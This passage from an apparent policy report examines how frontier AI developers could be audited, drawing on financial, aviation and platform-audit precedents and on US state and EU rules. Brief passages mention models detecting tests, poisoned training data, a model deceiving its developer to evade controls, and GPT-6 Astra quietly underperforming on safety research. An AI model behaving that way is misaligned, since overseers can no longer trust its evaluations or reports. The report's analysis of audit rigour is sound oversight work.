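Provenance is where a piece of evidence came from, and chain of custody is the record of everyone who has held it since. An auditor can ask who produced a red-team report, which model version it covers, who has handled the file and whether its hash still matches. The file should be unchanged even if the model has since changed. Records can also disappear, as when staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed large numbers of documents about Enron in 2001 while US regulators were starting to investigate. An AI auditor can guard against this by leaving copies with someone outside both the developer and the audit firm.

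Confirmation from an outside source is useful because the company can't edit the answer. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. According to press reports at the time, its auditor EY had for years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the bank directly. An auditor of an AI developer would make the same mistake by accepting the developer's copy of its cloud bill. The cloud provider can confirm the computing hours directly to the auditor, and an outside red team can send the auditor its full results.

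The evidence also has to come from a source with independent access to the answer. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34 per cent of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on such explanations would be checking the platform against its own inaccurate claims. The same goes for a chatbot's explanation of why it refused a request.

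Re-performance means the auditor repeats a control and compares the outcome with the company's. For instance, the auditor could apply a developer's banning policy to 20 suspicious accounts and check whether staff made the same decisions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* argues that existing skills in auditing IT and security transfer well to the systems around a model, and that governance audits need few specialised tools. But a control can work as described and still fail to serve its purpose. A filter that blocks a list of forbidden words will pass every time the auditor repeats the check, but it will still let through dangerous requests that avoid those words.

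Auditors in any field should also write down how their evidence leads to their conclusion, so that someone else can follow the reasoning. That rule carries over to AI audits, but a reviewer has to read the cited evidence as well as the argument. In Yoo's experiment with an AI auditor, many reports were right about the policy passage but cited evidence from a different case.

Limits on conflicts of interest don't depend on the model. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets audit rules for large online platforms, requires platforms to check whether an auditor has sold them other services. These include consulting, software development and even one-off tests of content moderation for the platform's internal use. Such a rule would have covered Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron. A strict version for frontier AI could exclude organisations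 that developers already pay to test their models, and few others have the necessary skills. A temporary exception with full disclosure might be reasonable while the field is small, though it would weaken the protection.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. They had the access and expertise that outside AI auditors often lack, but they were not independent of Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a US House committee later obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

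Independent reviewers could also have missed the problem if they had examined each part separately. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes the crashes as partly failures of system integration, meaning that parts and people did not work together properly. Analyses cited in the paper found that updated control software went into service without adequate review and that pilots had no training in dealing with related errors. Aviation responds to such failures by looking for evidence at the level where the fault would arise, so finding a fault in the whole system requires testing the whole system. That rule carries over directly to AI systems that combine a model with filters and tools.

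AI auditors could also borrow the employee survey as a form of evidence. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) says that the aviation agency's safety assessments include employees' views of the safety culture. An auditor could ask similar questions of everyone who works on a developer's tests and release decisions. A high rate of reported pressure would be a reason to check those decisions more closely, though it would not prove that a release was unsafe. Staff in a team of five may doubt that a survey is anonymous, so the auditor should collect the answers and report them only for larger groups.

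### Rules that need changes

**Audit sampling** works well on finished records. If a developer handled 4,000 alerts last year, an auditor can pick some at random and check whether staff followed the procedure. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, found that EY's audits of online platforms sampled 25 items from populations of more than 250. For smaller populations, EY sampled 10 per cent, with a minimum of five items. If it found an exception in a sample of 25, it tested at least 15 more.

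Those sizes may suit a check on paperwork, but a sample of 25 with no faults is still consistent with a fault rate of up to 11 per cent. A sample of 40 with one fault is consistent with about the same rate, so the extra items only restore the original level of confidence. EY's audit of Snapchat used an error margin of 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of items were faulty, a sample of 25 would contain none of them 28 per cent of the time.

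Sampling becomes weaker still when the system changes during the year. If a developer used four versions of a filter, a random sample of 25 decisions would include only about six from each, far too few to notice that the latest version was worse. An AI auditor should therefore sample each version separately, which is called stratified sampling. Sekwenz and colleagues discuss this method for platforms, where the groups could be languages, countries or types of content. They note that too many groups leave too few items in each to interpret, so the auditor has to choose the groups that matter most to the claim.

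**Materiality** thresholds have to be set separately for each claim, because safety failures have no common unit like money. A 5 per cent error rate might be tolerable for late replies to complaints, but for harmful biology requests it would mean serious help with 25 out of 500.

Accountants can sometimes offset an overstatement in one place against an understatement in another. AI auditors should not do this with safety failures, because if one product is safer than claimed and another is less safe, attackers will use the less safe one.

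**Penetration testing** is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the testers were unlucky, unskilled or short of time. An auditor can estimate how often testers miss weaknesses by planting some without telling them where they are. A team that finds six of ten can easily miss others. The estimate is too favourable if the planted weaknesses are easier to find than real ones.

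Repairs are also harder to verify in AI systems. After engineers fix an ordinary software flaw, the tester can usually confirm the fix by repeating the attack. But a model may refuse the same harmful request many times and then answer it, or answer a reworded version. Testers therefore have to repeat and vary the attack, and keep some variants secret so that the developer cannot just train the model to refuse the reported ones. They also have to allow for the model detecting that it is being tested, which is not a concern with a web server.

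### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers the closest precedent for auditing frontier AI developers. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for independent audits every year. Their recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, are opaque to outsiders and change constantly. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024.

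The European Commission wanted the audit reports to be comparable and provided templates for them. The auditors also had to reach reasonable assurance. But Solarova and colleagues found that auditors checked the same duties in very different ways on four platforms:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared its output before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the period |
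| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in separating minors from adults, but no figures | Accepted the age that users gave | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, leaving age checks unexamined |
| Target no adverts by sensitive personal data | Found that advertisers could not select such data | Noted who was contractually responsible for the data | Tested that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

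Finding an option in a menu shows that users can change a setting, but not that the change affects what they see. KPMG, TikTok's auditor, said it lacked enough evidence about all the changes to the platform's recommender systems. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. A reader comparing the conclusions could therefore think a platform was less compliant when its auditor was only more candid. Solarova and colleagues read only the public reports, and the confidential annexes may contain more testing.

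Eight platforms popular with influencers all passed their audits on another duty, to let users label commercial content. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports that the auditors seemed to interpret the duty differently and checked it with varying rigor. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* adds that the first reports lacked detail about data, metrics and methods, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much the differences mattered.

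#### Who sets the standard?

Part of the problem was that companies supplied much of the standard they were audited against. Under the Commission's regulation, auditors should base their criteria on the benchmarks a platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor has reservations about, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments".

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel gives the example of Facebook, which defined the law's requirement for "timely" decisions on users' complaints as decisions within 72 hours. Facebook's contract with its auditor, EY, stated that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. Holznagel argues that the regulation allows auditors to use a platform's metrics but not its interpretation of the law, since otherwise they end up checking whether the company follows its own interpretation.

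Judging companies against their own benchmarks can reverse their ranking. Suppose one platform promises decisions within 72 hours and takes 70, while another promises them within 24 and takes 30. Only the first meets its benchmark, although the second is more than twice as fast. The same could happen if AI developers set different danger thresholds in their safety policies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of only validating the company's choices. That would help if auditors agreed on a standard, but companies would still be hard to compare if each auditor used a different one.

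EY also said it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems, partly because algorithms may not work consistently as intended. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in other audits. Holznagel thinks the auditors gave up on the hardest part of their job. An equivalent audit of a frontier AI developer would cover everything except how the model behaves.

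#### Gaps during investigations

In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on four platforms' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. The auditors' industry group advised members to withhold conclusions in many such cases, since the Commission might have relevant evidence that the auditors had not seen. That possibility is a good reason to qualify a conclusion, but auditors should still examine how the platform meets these duties, because an investigation often indicates where an audit would be most useful.

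FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave conclusions despite an investigation. It was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk duties. X declined to follow its recommendations on those duties and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. Albert notes that the law permits a change of auditor and that some other EU rules require regular rotation. The timing still shows why rotation at a fixed date gives better protection than letting a company choose when to switch.

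According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every first-round audit report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. The auditors seem to have been more willing to fault compliance with specific duties than with open-ended ones.

The third round, published in late 2026, was similarly mixed. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Deloitte excluded seven potential risks from its audit of the shopping site Shein because of investigations. But FTI judged that the pornography site Pornhub was failing to protect minors for a second year. It also found that the online marketplace AliExpress had not shown that its safeguards against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough, although AliExpress had rated its fraud risk as "very low". An auditor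 can therefore contradict a company under the existing rules.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and observe how the system responds. To check the rule on adverts, for example, an auditor could set up accounts that behave identically and differ only in the user's age, then compare the adverts they receive. This tests the system's behaviour rather than its documentation. The results can depend on small choices, such as the length of each session, so the auditor should decide beforehand which settings to use and test several. AI auditors already test models in much the same way, and can learn from the DSA audits to run these tests from ordinary accounts throughout the year.

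### Rules that need stable, comparable outputs

#### Type approval

In type approval, a regulator tests one specimen of a product, such as a car, and approves the whole model line. The manufacturer must then keep production in line with the approved design. AI suits this better than cars do in one respect, because two copies of a weights file can be identical. But those copies can run with different prompts, filters and tools, and an update creates something the regulator hasn't tested.

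A product can also behave differently when it is tested. In 2015, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars were stable and the measurements were repeatable and used an agreed unit, but the results did not reflect emissions on the road. European rules now include emissions tests on the road, much as AI developers replay real conversations to make tests harder to detect.

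Examining a finished product may miss some faults even if the product doesn't react to being examined. Manheim and colleagues point out that regulators of medicines and nuclear power oversee the whole process, since nobody can tell from the final product alone whether it is safe. The same applies to AI when someone has tampered with the training data without leaving a visible sign in the finished model. A regulator could still approve a frozen AI system for a narrow use, but would need evidence about its training, and the approval would have to end when the system changed.

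#### "Proven in use"

Engineers sometimes accept a component because it has worked for a long time without a dangerous failure. This argument requires that the new use resemble the old one, that the component stay the same, and that someone would have noticed any dangerous failures.

Popular AI systems build up a track record quickly. A chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day reaches 200 million in 20 days. If it had no serious failures in that time, its rate of serious failures would probably be below 1.5 in 100 million conversations. But OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna in free ChatGPT 22 days after launch, so a developer may have to start counting again almost as soon as the record becomes useful.

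Unnoticed failures are a bigger obstacle. People usually notice when a pump bursts, but someone who gets help with a weapon has reason to keep quiet. If monitoring catches only one serious failure in ten, a record with no detected failures is consistent with a failure rate ten times as high as it would be if monitoring caught them all. A record of use is therefore much better evidence about failures that users complain about, such as lost files, than about successful misuse.

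#### Comparison between laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. For example, an organiser might send pieces of the same steel bar to ten laboratories. If nine measure almost the same strength and the tenth gets a very different result, there is probably a problem with the tenth laboratory's equipment or method.

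Suppose three AI laboratories test the same frozen model on the same tasks, each with its own harness, and obtain success rates of 41, 43 and 60 per cent. If the third laboratory found a better way to bring out the model's abilities without letting it cheat, its result is the most informative of the three about what the model can do, and averaging would hide it. If the laboratories were measuring a steel bar instead, the third result would be the one to investigate.

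The laboratories should therefore compare results in two stages. In the first, they all use the same harness, settings and scoring, so that a large difference points to an error by one of them. In the second, each tests the model with its own best method, and the others try to reproduce the highest score.

#### Year-on-year analysis and ratings

An auditor who sees a company's profits double while its sales stay flat will ask why. Comparing one year with the next can reveal errors with little work, but only if the company measures the same things in both years. Scott and Jahangir found that such comparisons had become harder by the third round of DSA reports. Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram into one, which cut the number of pages by 45 per cent, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing, Pornhub, XVideos and Shein also changed their scoring.

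Some of those changes may be improvements, but a company that replaces its scoring method can hide a rise in risk, even unintentionally. When companies change an accounting policy, they generally recalculate the previous year's figures so that readers can compare the two years. An AI developer that changes a safety test could similarly report the new model's result under both the old and new methods for at least one release.

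Comparing ratings across companies is also difficult, because each company may have chosen its own tests. If one developer reports that its model resists 99 per cent of attacks and another reports 95 per cent, the second may just have tested against stronger attacks.

### Building comparability

AI auditing has no common measures of this kind yet. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, contrast it with fields such as finance, which have established tools and metrics. The review by Davis and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows how much current practice varies. They screened 4,259 documents and selected 58 about audits that looked beyond the model to how parts of a system work together. The proposals among them used more than 28 approaches. Across all 58 documents, the audits aimed to assess 33 qualities, with each document covering seven on average.

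The documents sometimes used the same word to mean different things. In some, "completeness" meant that the data going into a model covered every relevant category, while in others it meant that the audit covered every setting in which people used the system. Two audits could therefore both rate a system as complete without checking any of the same things. Some audits presented as system assessments measured only the model. The review's literature search ended in November 2024, so it misses newer work. About two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, so some of the variety reflects ideas that nobody had yet tested.

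#### Re-testing older models

METR re-tested models when it changed its set of tasks. Without re-testing, a difference in scores could come from the models or from the tasks. Suppose model A scored 60 per cent on the old tasks and the newer model B scores 50 per cent on the new ones. If the testers also run A on the new tasks and it scores 35 per cent, they can see that B is stronger and that the new tasks are harder.

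Several older models make a better link than one, because A might be unusually bad at the new kind of task. The method also depends on older models remaining available, because testers can't rerun the version they scored if a developer withdraws it or changes it under the same name. Developers could prevent this by keeping a frozen copy of each major release, with its filters, prompts and settings, and giving auditors access to it.

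#### The same scenarios for every developer

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan ran models from several developers through the same 25 scenarios. A shared test removes the advantage a developer gets from choosing an easy one. It also lets readers see whether a problem affects one company or the whole industry.

Twenty-five scenarios are still a small sample for comparing models with similar failure rates. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always misbehaves in one and never in the rest has a failure rate of 4 per cent. A gap of 4 percentage points between two models could therefore come entirely from one scenario, no matter how often the testers repeated it. Large gaps that appear in many scenarios are much stronger evidence. A rating should also give the result for each scenario, since a user who needs an agent to handle files may not care how it performs in a simulated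 negotiation.

#### Keeping the test data secret

In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an evaluation programme with a sequestered testbed, which keeps the test data away from developers to prevent contamination (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, 2026). Organisations contribute data, developers submit models, and NIST measures all the models on the same data with the same metrics and publishes the results.

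The programme is voluntary, and its first three tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would help with a weapon. But the design could work for safety tests, particularly those that would be dangerous to publish. Outsiders can't find broken tasks in a test they can't see, so someone independent of both NIST and the developers would need to inspect the tasks and publish the share that were faulty.

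#### What a fixed setup loses

A shared harness can rank models in the wrong order because it can understate some models' capabilities more than others'. Suppose model A completes 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with the standard harness and 55 per cent with its best one. Model B completes 45 per cent with the standard harness but 70 per cent with a note-taking tool. The standard test ranks A as more capable, but an attacker would choose B and give it the tool.

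For a safety decision, the best result, 70 per cent, matters more. But if testers reported only each model's best result, a difference between models might reflect how much effort went into each harness. Reporting the standard result as well solves most of this problem, and the gap between the two shows how much the harness affects the result.

Fixed tests also become outdated. Manheim and colleagues note that in less than a year ChatGPT changed its underlying model and began to use and create images, so a test standard written for the original version would have missed much of what the later one could do. They propose a standing board to keep audit standards up to date, rather than a permanent list of tests. However, frequent revisions could make it impossible to compare one year's results with the next.

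As a compromise, testers could keep a core of secret tasks unchanged for several years and add new ones each year. They would run some older models on the additions, as METR did, and retire a core task once most models passed it or there was reason to think it had leaked. The core would show trends and the additions would catch new abilities, but testers would still have to measure evaluation awareness each year alongside the score. Otherwise they could mistake a growing ability to spot tests for an improvement in safety.

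## What do laws and published standards require as evidence?

The laws on frontier AI in California, New York, Illinois and the EU mainly require companies to explain how they manage the most serious risks and to report what their assessments found. They do not specify a test that every developer must run.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws require disclosure but no audit. The Illinois act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor begin on 1 January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require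 independent audits of frontier models.

In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers can sign the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show how they comply, but signing is not conclusive proof. The Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

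The three states' laws place their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed causes, so the laws cover the example claim.

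| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | AI Act duties in force; Code voluntary |
| Main evidence | Published framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, plus a yearly audit report | Report on each model, with test results and reasons for accepting the risk |
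| Who checks | State office receives reports; no auditor | Same | Independent auditor | EU regulator and, with two exceptions, outside evaluators |
| Checker's access | Not specified | Not specified | All "reasonably necessary" materials | Models with the fewest safeguards, written reasoning, some internal data |
| Updates | Yearly review of the framework; new report for a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, plus the yearly audit | When the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold; usually every six months for the most capable models |
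| Redactions | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal duties | Same | Same | Regulator sees everything except national security secrets; public sees a summary |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the highest EU fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

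### Disclosure in California and New York

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains SB 53's main reporting duties. A large developer must describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessments and the risks of models used only by staff. At each release, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It doesn't have to report the number of trials, the margin of error or the elicitation method. For the example claim, a paragraph reporting that the company tested its safeguards and found the risk acceptable would probably be enough.

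The full act, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. If a developer promises to send each system 500 harmful requests and cancel the release if more than 3 per cent succeed, the Attorney General can easily prove a breach. A breach would be much harder to prove if the developer had promised only to assess its safeguards appropriately.

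Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a case could depend on what evidence the company had at the time. For example, a developer's report that its safeguards blocked all 500 requests in a test may be misleading, even if true, if it leaves out two runs with worse results. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and would first have to learn about the omitted runs.

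An employee could reveal the missing runs, but SB 53 would not clearly protect one who told an outside evaluator such as METR or Apollo. It bars retaliation against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not on that list.

New York's law closely follows California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for trial counts and margins of error without another law.

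*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning behind this design. The state trusts companies to devise their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The disclosures should also help legislators write better laws later.

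SB 53 specifies what developers must disclose in much more detail than how anyone is to verify it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the act gives it no express right to test a model, read a full assessment or send in an auditor. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

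The second point matters because most of the act's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a model broke into another company's database and nobody was hurt, its developer might not have to report the break-in unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers in Illinois to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports, which also bans false and misleading statements. The auditor therefore has to consider whether the company's public claims about catastrophic risk are true, as well as whether it published the right documents.

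The audit report must describe the methods, the information reviewed and any material deviations from the law, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs it. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the act does not require it to change auditors after a set period.

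The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention interviews or tests on the model. An auditor could argue that the model is necessary material, but the wording gives some support to a developer that disagrees. Without access to the model, the auditor could read the report on the 500 requests but couldn't repeat the test.

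Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Even if these two offices request the report, they are entitled only to a version with the permitted redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public disclosure, so the legislators apparently expected them to obtain some. But if the developer refuses to provide one, the state may be unable to read the evidence behind the auditor's conclusion.

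Illinois gives employees broader protection than California in one respect. Its general whistleblower law will bar retaliation against an employee who discloses a violation of the act in good faith, and it does not limit who may receive the disclosure, so the recipient could be the auditor.

### The EU Code

The Code comes closest to requiring a safety case. Before placing a model on the market, a developer that has signed the Code must complete a Model Report explaining in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The report includes every evaluation result relevant to those risks, with the tasks, scoring and elicitation methods. The developer sends the report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for general-purpose models. The report may be up to 15 business days late if the developer provides the main reasoning on time and the AI Office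 considers the developer to be acting in good faith.

The developer must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These could show the regulator what the tasks looked like and whether the grading made sense, but five samples are too few to reliably find uncommon faults. If a grader misjudged 10 per cent of answers, five random samples would include no misjudged answers 59 per cent of the time. The regulator would need 29 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a misjudged answer. It can ask for more than five samples, and probably should for the example claim.

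Of the four instruments, only the European Commission's Code sets a standard for test quality. Results must be accurate in the test setting, a reasonable guide to behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The Code suggests ways to show this, such as adequate sample sizes, checks that test data did not enter training, and repeated runs under different conditions, but doesn't require developers to use any particular one. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that developers' elicitation must match the abilities of likely attackers and guard against deception by the model.

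#### Outside evaluators

Developers must also have qualified, independent evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) allows exceptions when the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts or when the model is as safe as one already assessed. Because evaluators are scarce, the first exception could apply often. A developer that uses either exception must justify it in the Model Report.

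To use the second exception, the developer must show that the model scores at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and that no known difference would materially increase the risk. A model that quietly underperforms, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research, could meet the first condition even if it is more capable than the earlier model. The developer might then skip the outside evaluation most likely to reveal the underperformance.

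After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the second exception applies. The developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and can ordinarily delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Apart from these findings, the public sees only a summary of the Model Report, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still describes the summaries as a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework.

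#### What the board hears

Commitment 8 of the Code requires someone inside the company and, "as appropriate", someone outside it to assure the board, or another independent body, that the company manages these risks adequately. A company can meet this duty by giving the job to a head of internal audit with a supporting team, so an outside audit is optional in many cases. The companies that signed the September pledge, by contrast, agreed to hire an external auditor. Under the Code, a company should also assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products.

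The Code suggests anonymous surveys as one way to find out whether staff are comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys could alert the board to pressure that managers leave out of their reports, as the Boeing survey might have done.

#### When the evidence must change

The Code is also more definite about updates than the state laws are. In the hypothetical March-to-June case, adding web access in May would probably require a new Model Report, because the Code lists access to additional tools as one of the grounds. The developer would have to finish that report before releasing the change. The jailbreak published in June could also require an update, since it undermines the earlier tests.

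In California, the developer's own framework describes how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A jailbreak does not modify the model, so it would not require a new report. The developer might still have to act if it committed in its framework to responding to new attacks.

### What the voluntary standards add

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including the evaluator's independence, adequate access and freedom to choose methods. Payment must not depend on the results. California and New York require developers to report only how far outsiders took part, so a developer there could report an outside evaluation without revealing that it had dictated the method. Under AEF-1, evaluators can disclose which conditions a developer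 did not meet, as SecureBio did after its short test of OpenAI's Astra model. A developer can still hire an evaluator that doesn't follow the standard.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes them as a way to confirm claims and supply missing expertise. But if developers decide when an assessment is appropriate, they can leave out the tests most likely to embarrass them.

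The US standards agency NIST is working on more general rules for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A NIST report lists methods and metrics for this work among the areas that urgently need standards. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft* outlines a framework for choosing suitable tests but avoids detailed instructions because the methods are changing so quickly. NIST plans to hand the draft to international standards bodies and have no more say over the result than an ordinary contributor. The framework may help a developer plan its evidence, but an auditor couldn't use it to reject a particular test as inadequate.

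The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, asked NIST to add an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). This seems sensible, because a test plan for a program that reads X-rays is of little use for testing jailbreaks. The Forum also recommended its own technical reports as a source of emerging practices, so NIST would need evidence from people the developers don't employ.

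Governments are also preparing guidance together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators reporting tests of dangerous abilities should publish the purpose and method but withhold sensitive test data and details of successful attacks. For the example claim, the state laws don't require the number of requests, the testers' skill or the failure rate, but an evaluator could publish all three while keeping the requests secret.

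The instruments that set definite conditions differ most on whether test results are reliable:

| | Reliability | Verifiability | Representativeness | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not addressed | Developers report outsiders' involvement and face penalties for false statements | Frameworks must cover internal use | New or substantially modified models need a new report |
| New York | Not addressed, but the state office could add rules | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
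| Illinois | Not addressed for tests | An auditor sees unredacted material | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit |
| EU Code | Results must be accurate and reproducible | The regulator gets results and samples; outsiders test most models | Results must be a guide to behaviour outside the test | Listed changes require an update |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators choose the method and should have enough time | Evaluators are independent and have adequate access | Left to the evaluator | Not addressed |

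### How detailed should the criteria be?

Precise criteria let readers compare companies and let regulators prove a violation. Without them, the first Illinois audits could be as hard to compare as the audits of online platforms under the Digital Services Act. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standards exist for deciding whether a safeguard against biological weapons works.

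A law that specifies precisely what evidence developers must provide could lock in a bad method. If legislators had required scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, developers would still have to report them, although OpenAI has since abandoned both that test and the successor it recommended. Developers would also have had a reason to train their models for the required test.

A precise rule can also direct auditors to the wrong question. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center also warns that badly designed assessments could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people or protect AI companies more than the public. A frontier AI law would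 also be too narrow if it required a detailed biology test of the public chatbot but ignored the models that the developer's own staff use.

A law that specifies what developers must report but leaves the choice of tests open would avoid much of this conflict. Benchmarks become outdated, but readers will always need the test details that OpenAI's playbook lists, along with the margin of error. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require both. A developer could still run a poor test and report it properly, so an independent assessor would also have to judge whether the test suits the claim.

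Someone has to decide which tests are good enough. Manheim and colleagues argue that just issuing more audit standards could do harm, because the standards would be inconsistent and companies would ignore them. They propose an AI audit standards board that would develop audit methods and revise them as the technology changes, much as the PCAOB and IAASB do for financial auditors. The board could withdraw a benchmark that is no longer useful without a legislative vote.

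Such a board would have to work much faster than the boards that set standards for financial audits. The IAASB allowed about 18 months between approving its new rules on audit evidence and their first use. A developer that released a major model every 110 days would release about five in that time. The board would also need members who understand frontier models but don't depend on the companies that build them, and few such people exist. If companies dominated the board, they could weaken the standards for everyone at once.

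Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California has passed two further laws. One requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. The other creates a register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study licensing. Registration can keep out unqualified auditors, but it doesn't specify what evidence auditors should accept.

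A board's standards would have little effect unless a law or contract required auditors to use them. The Illinois act may not need an amendment to do this, since the standards could come to count as "generally accepted". If no board has produced standards by January 2028, the first Illinois auditors will have to choose their own.

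## How has the evidence held up in reviews carried out so far?

Outside reviewers have so far worked without agreed standards, on terms they negotiated with each developer. METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI are especially useful for judging the evidence, because METR explains what it could not check as well as what it concluded.

### Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report

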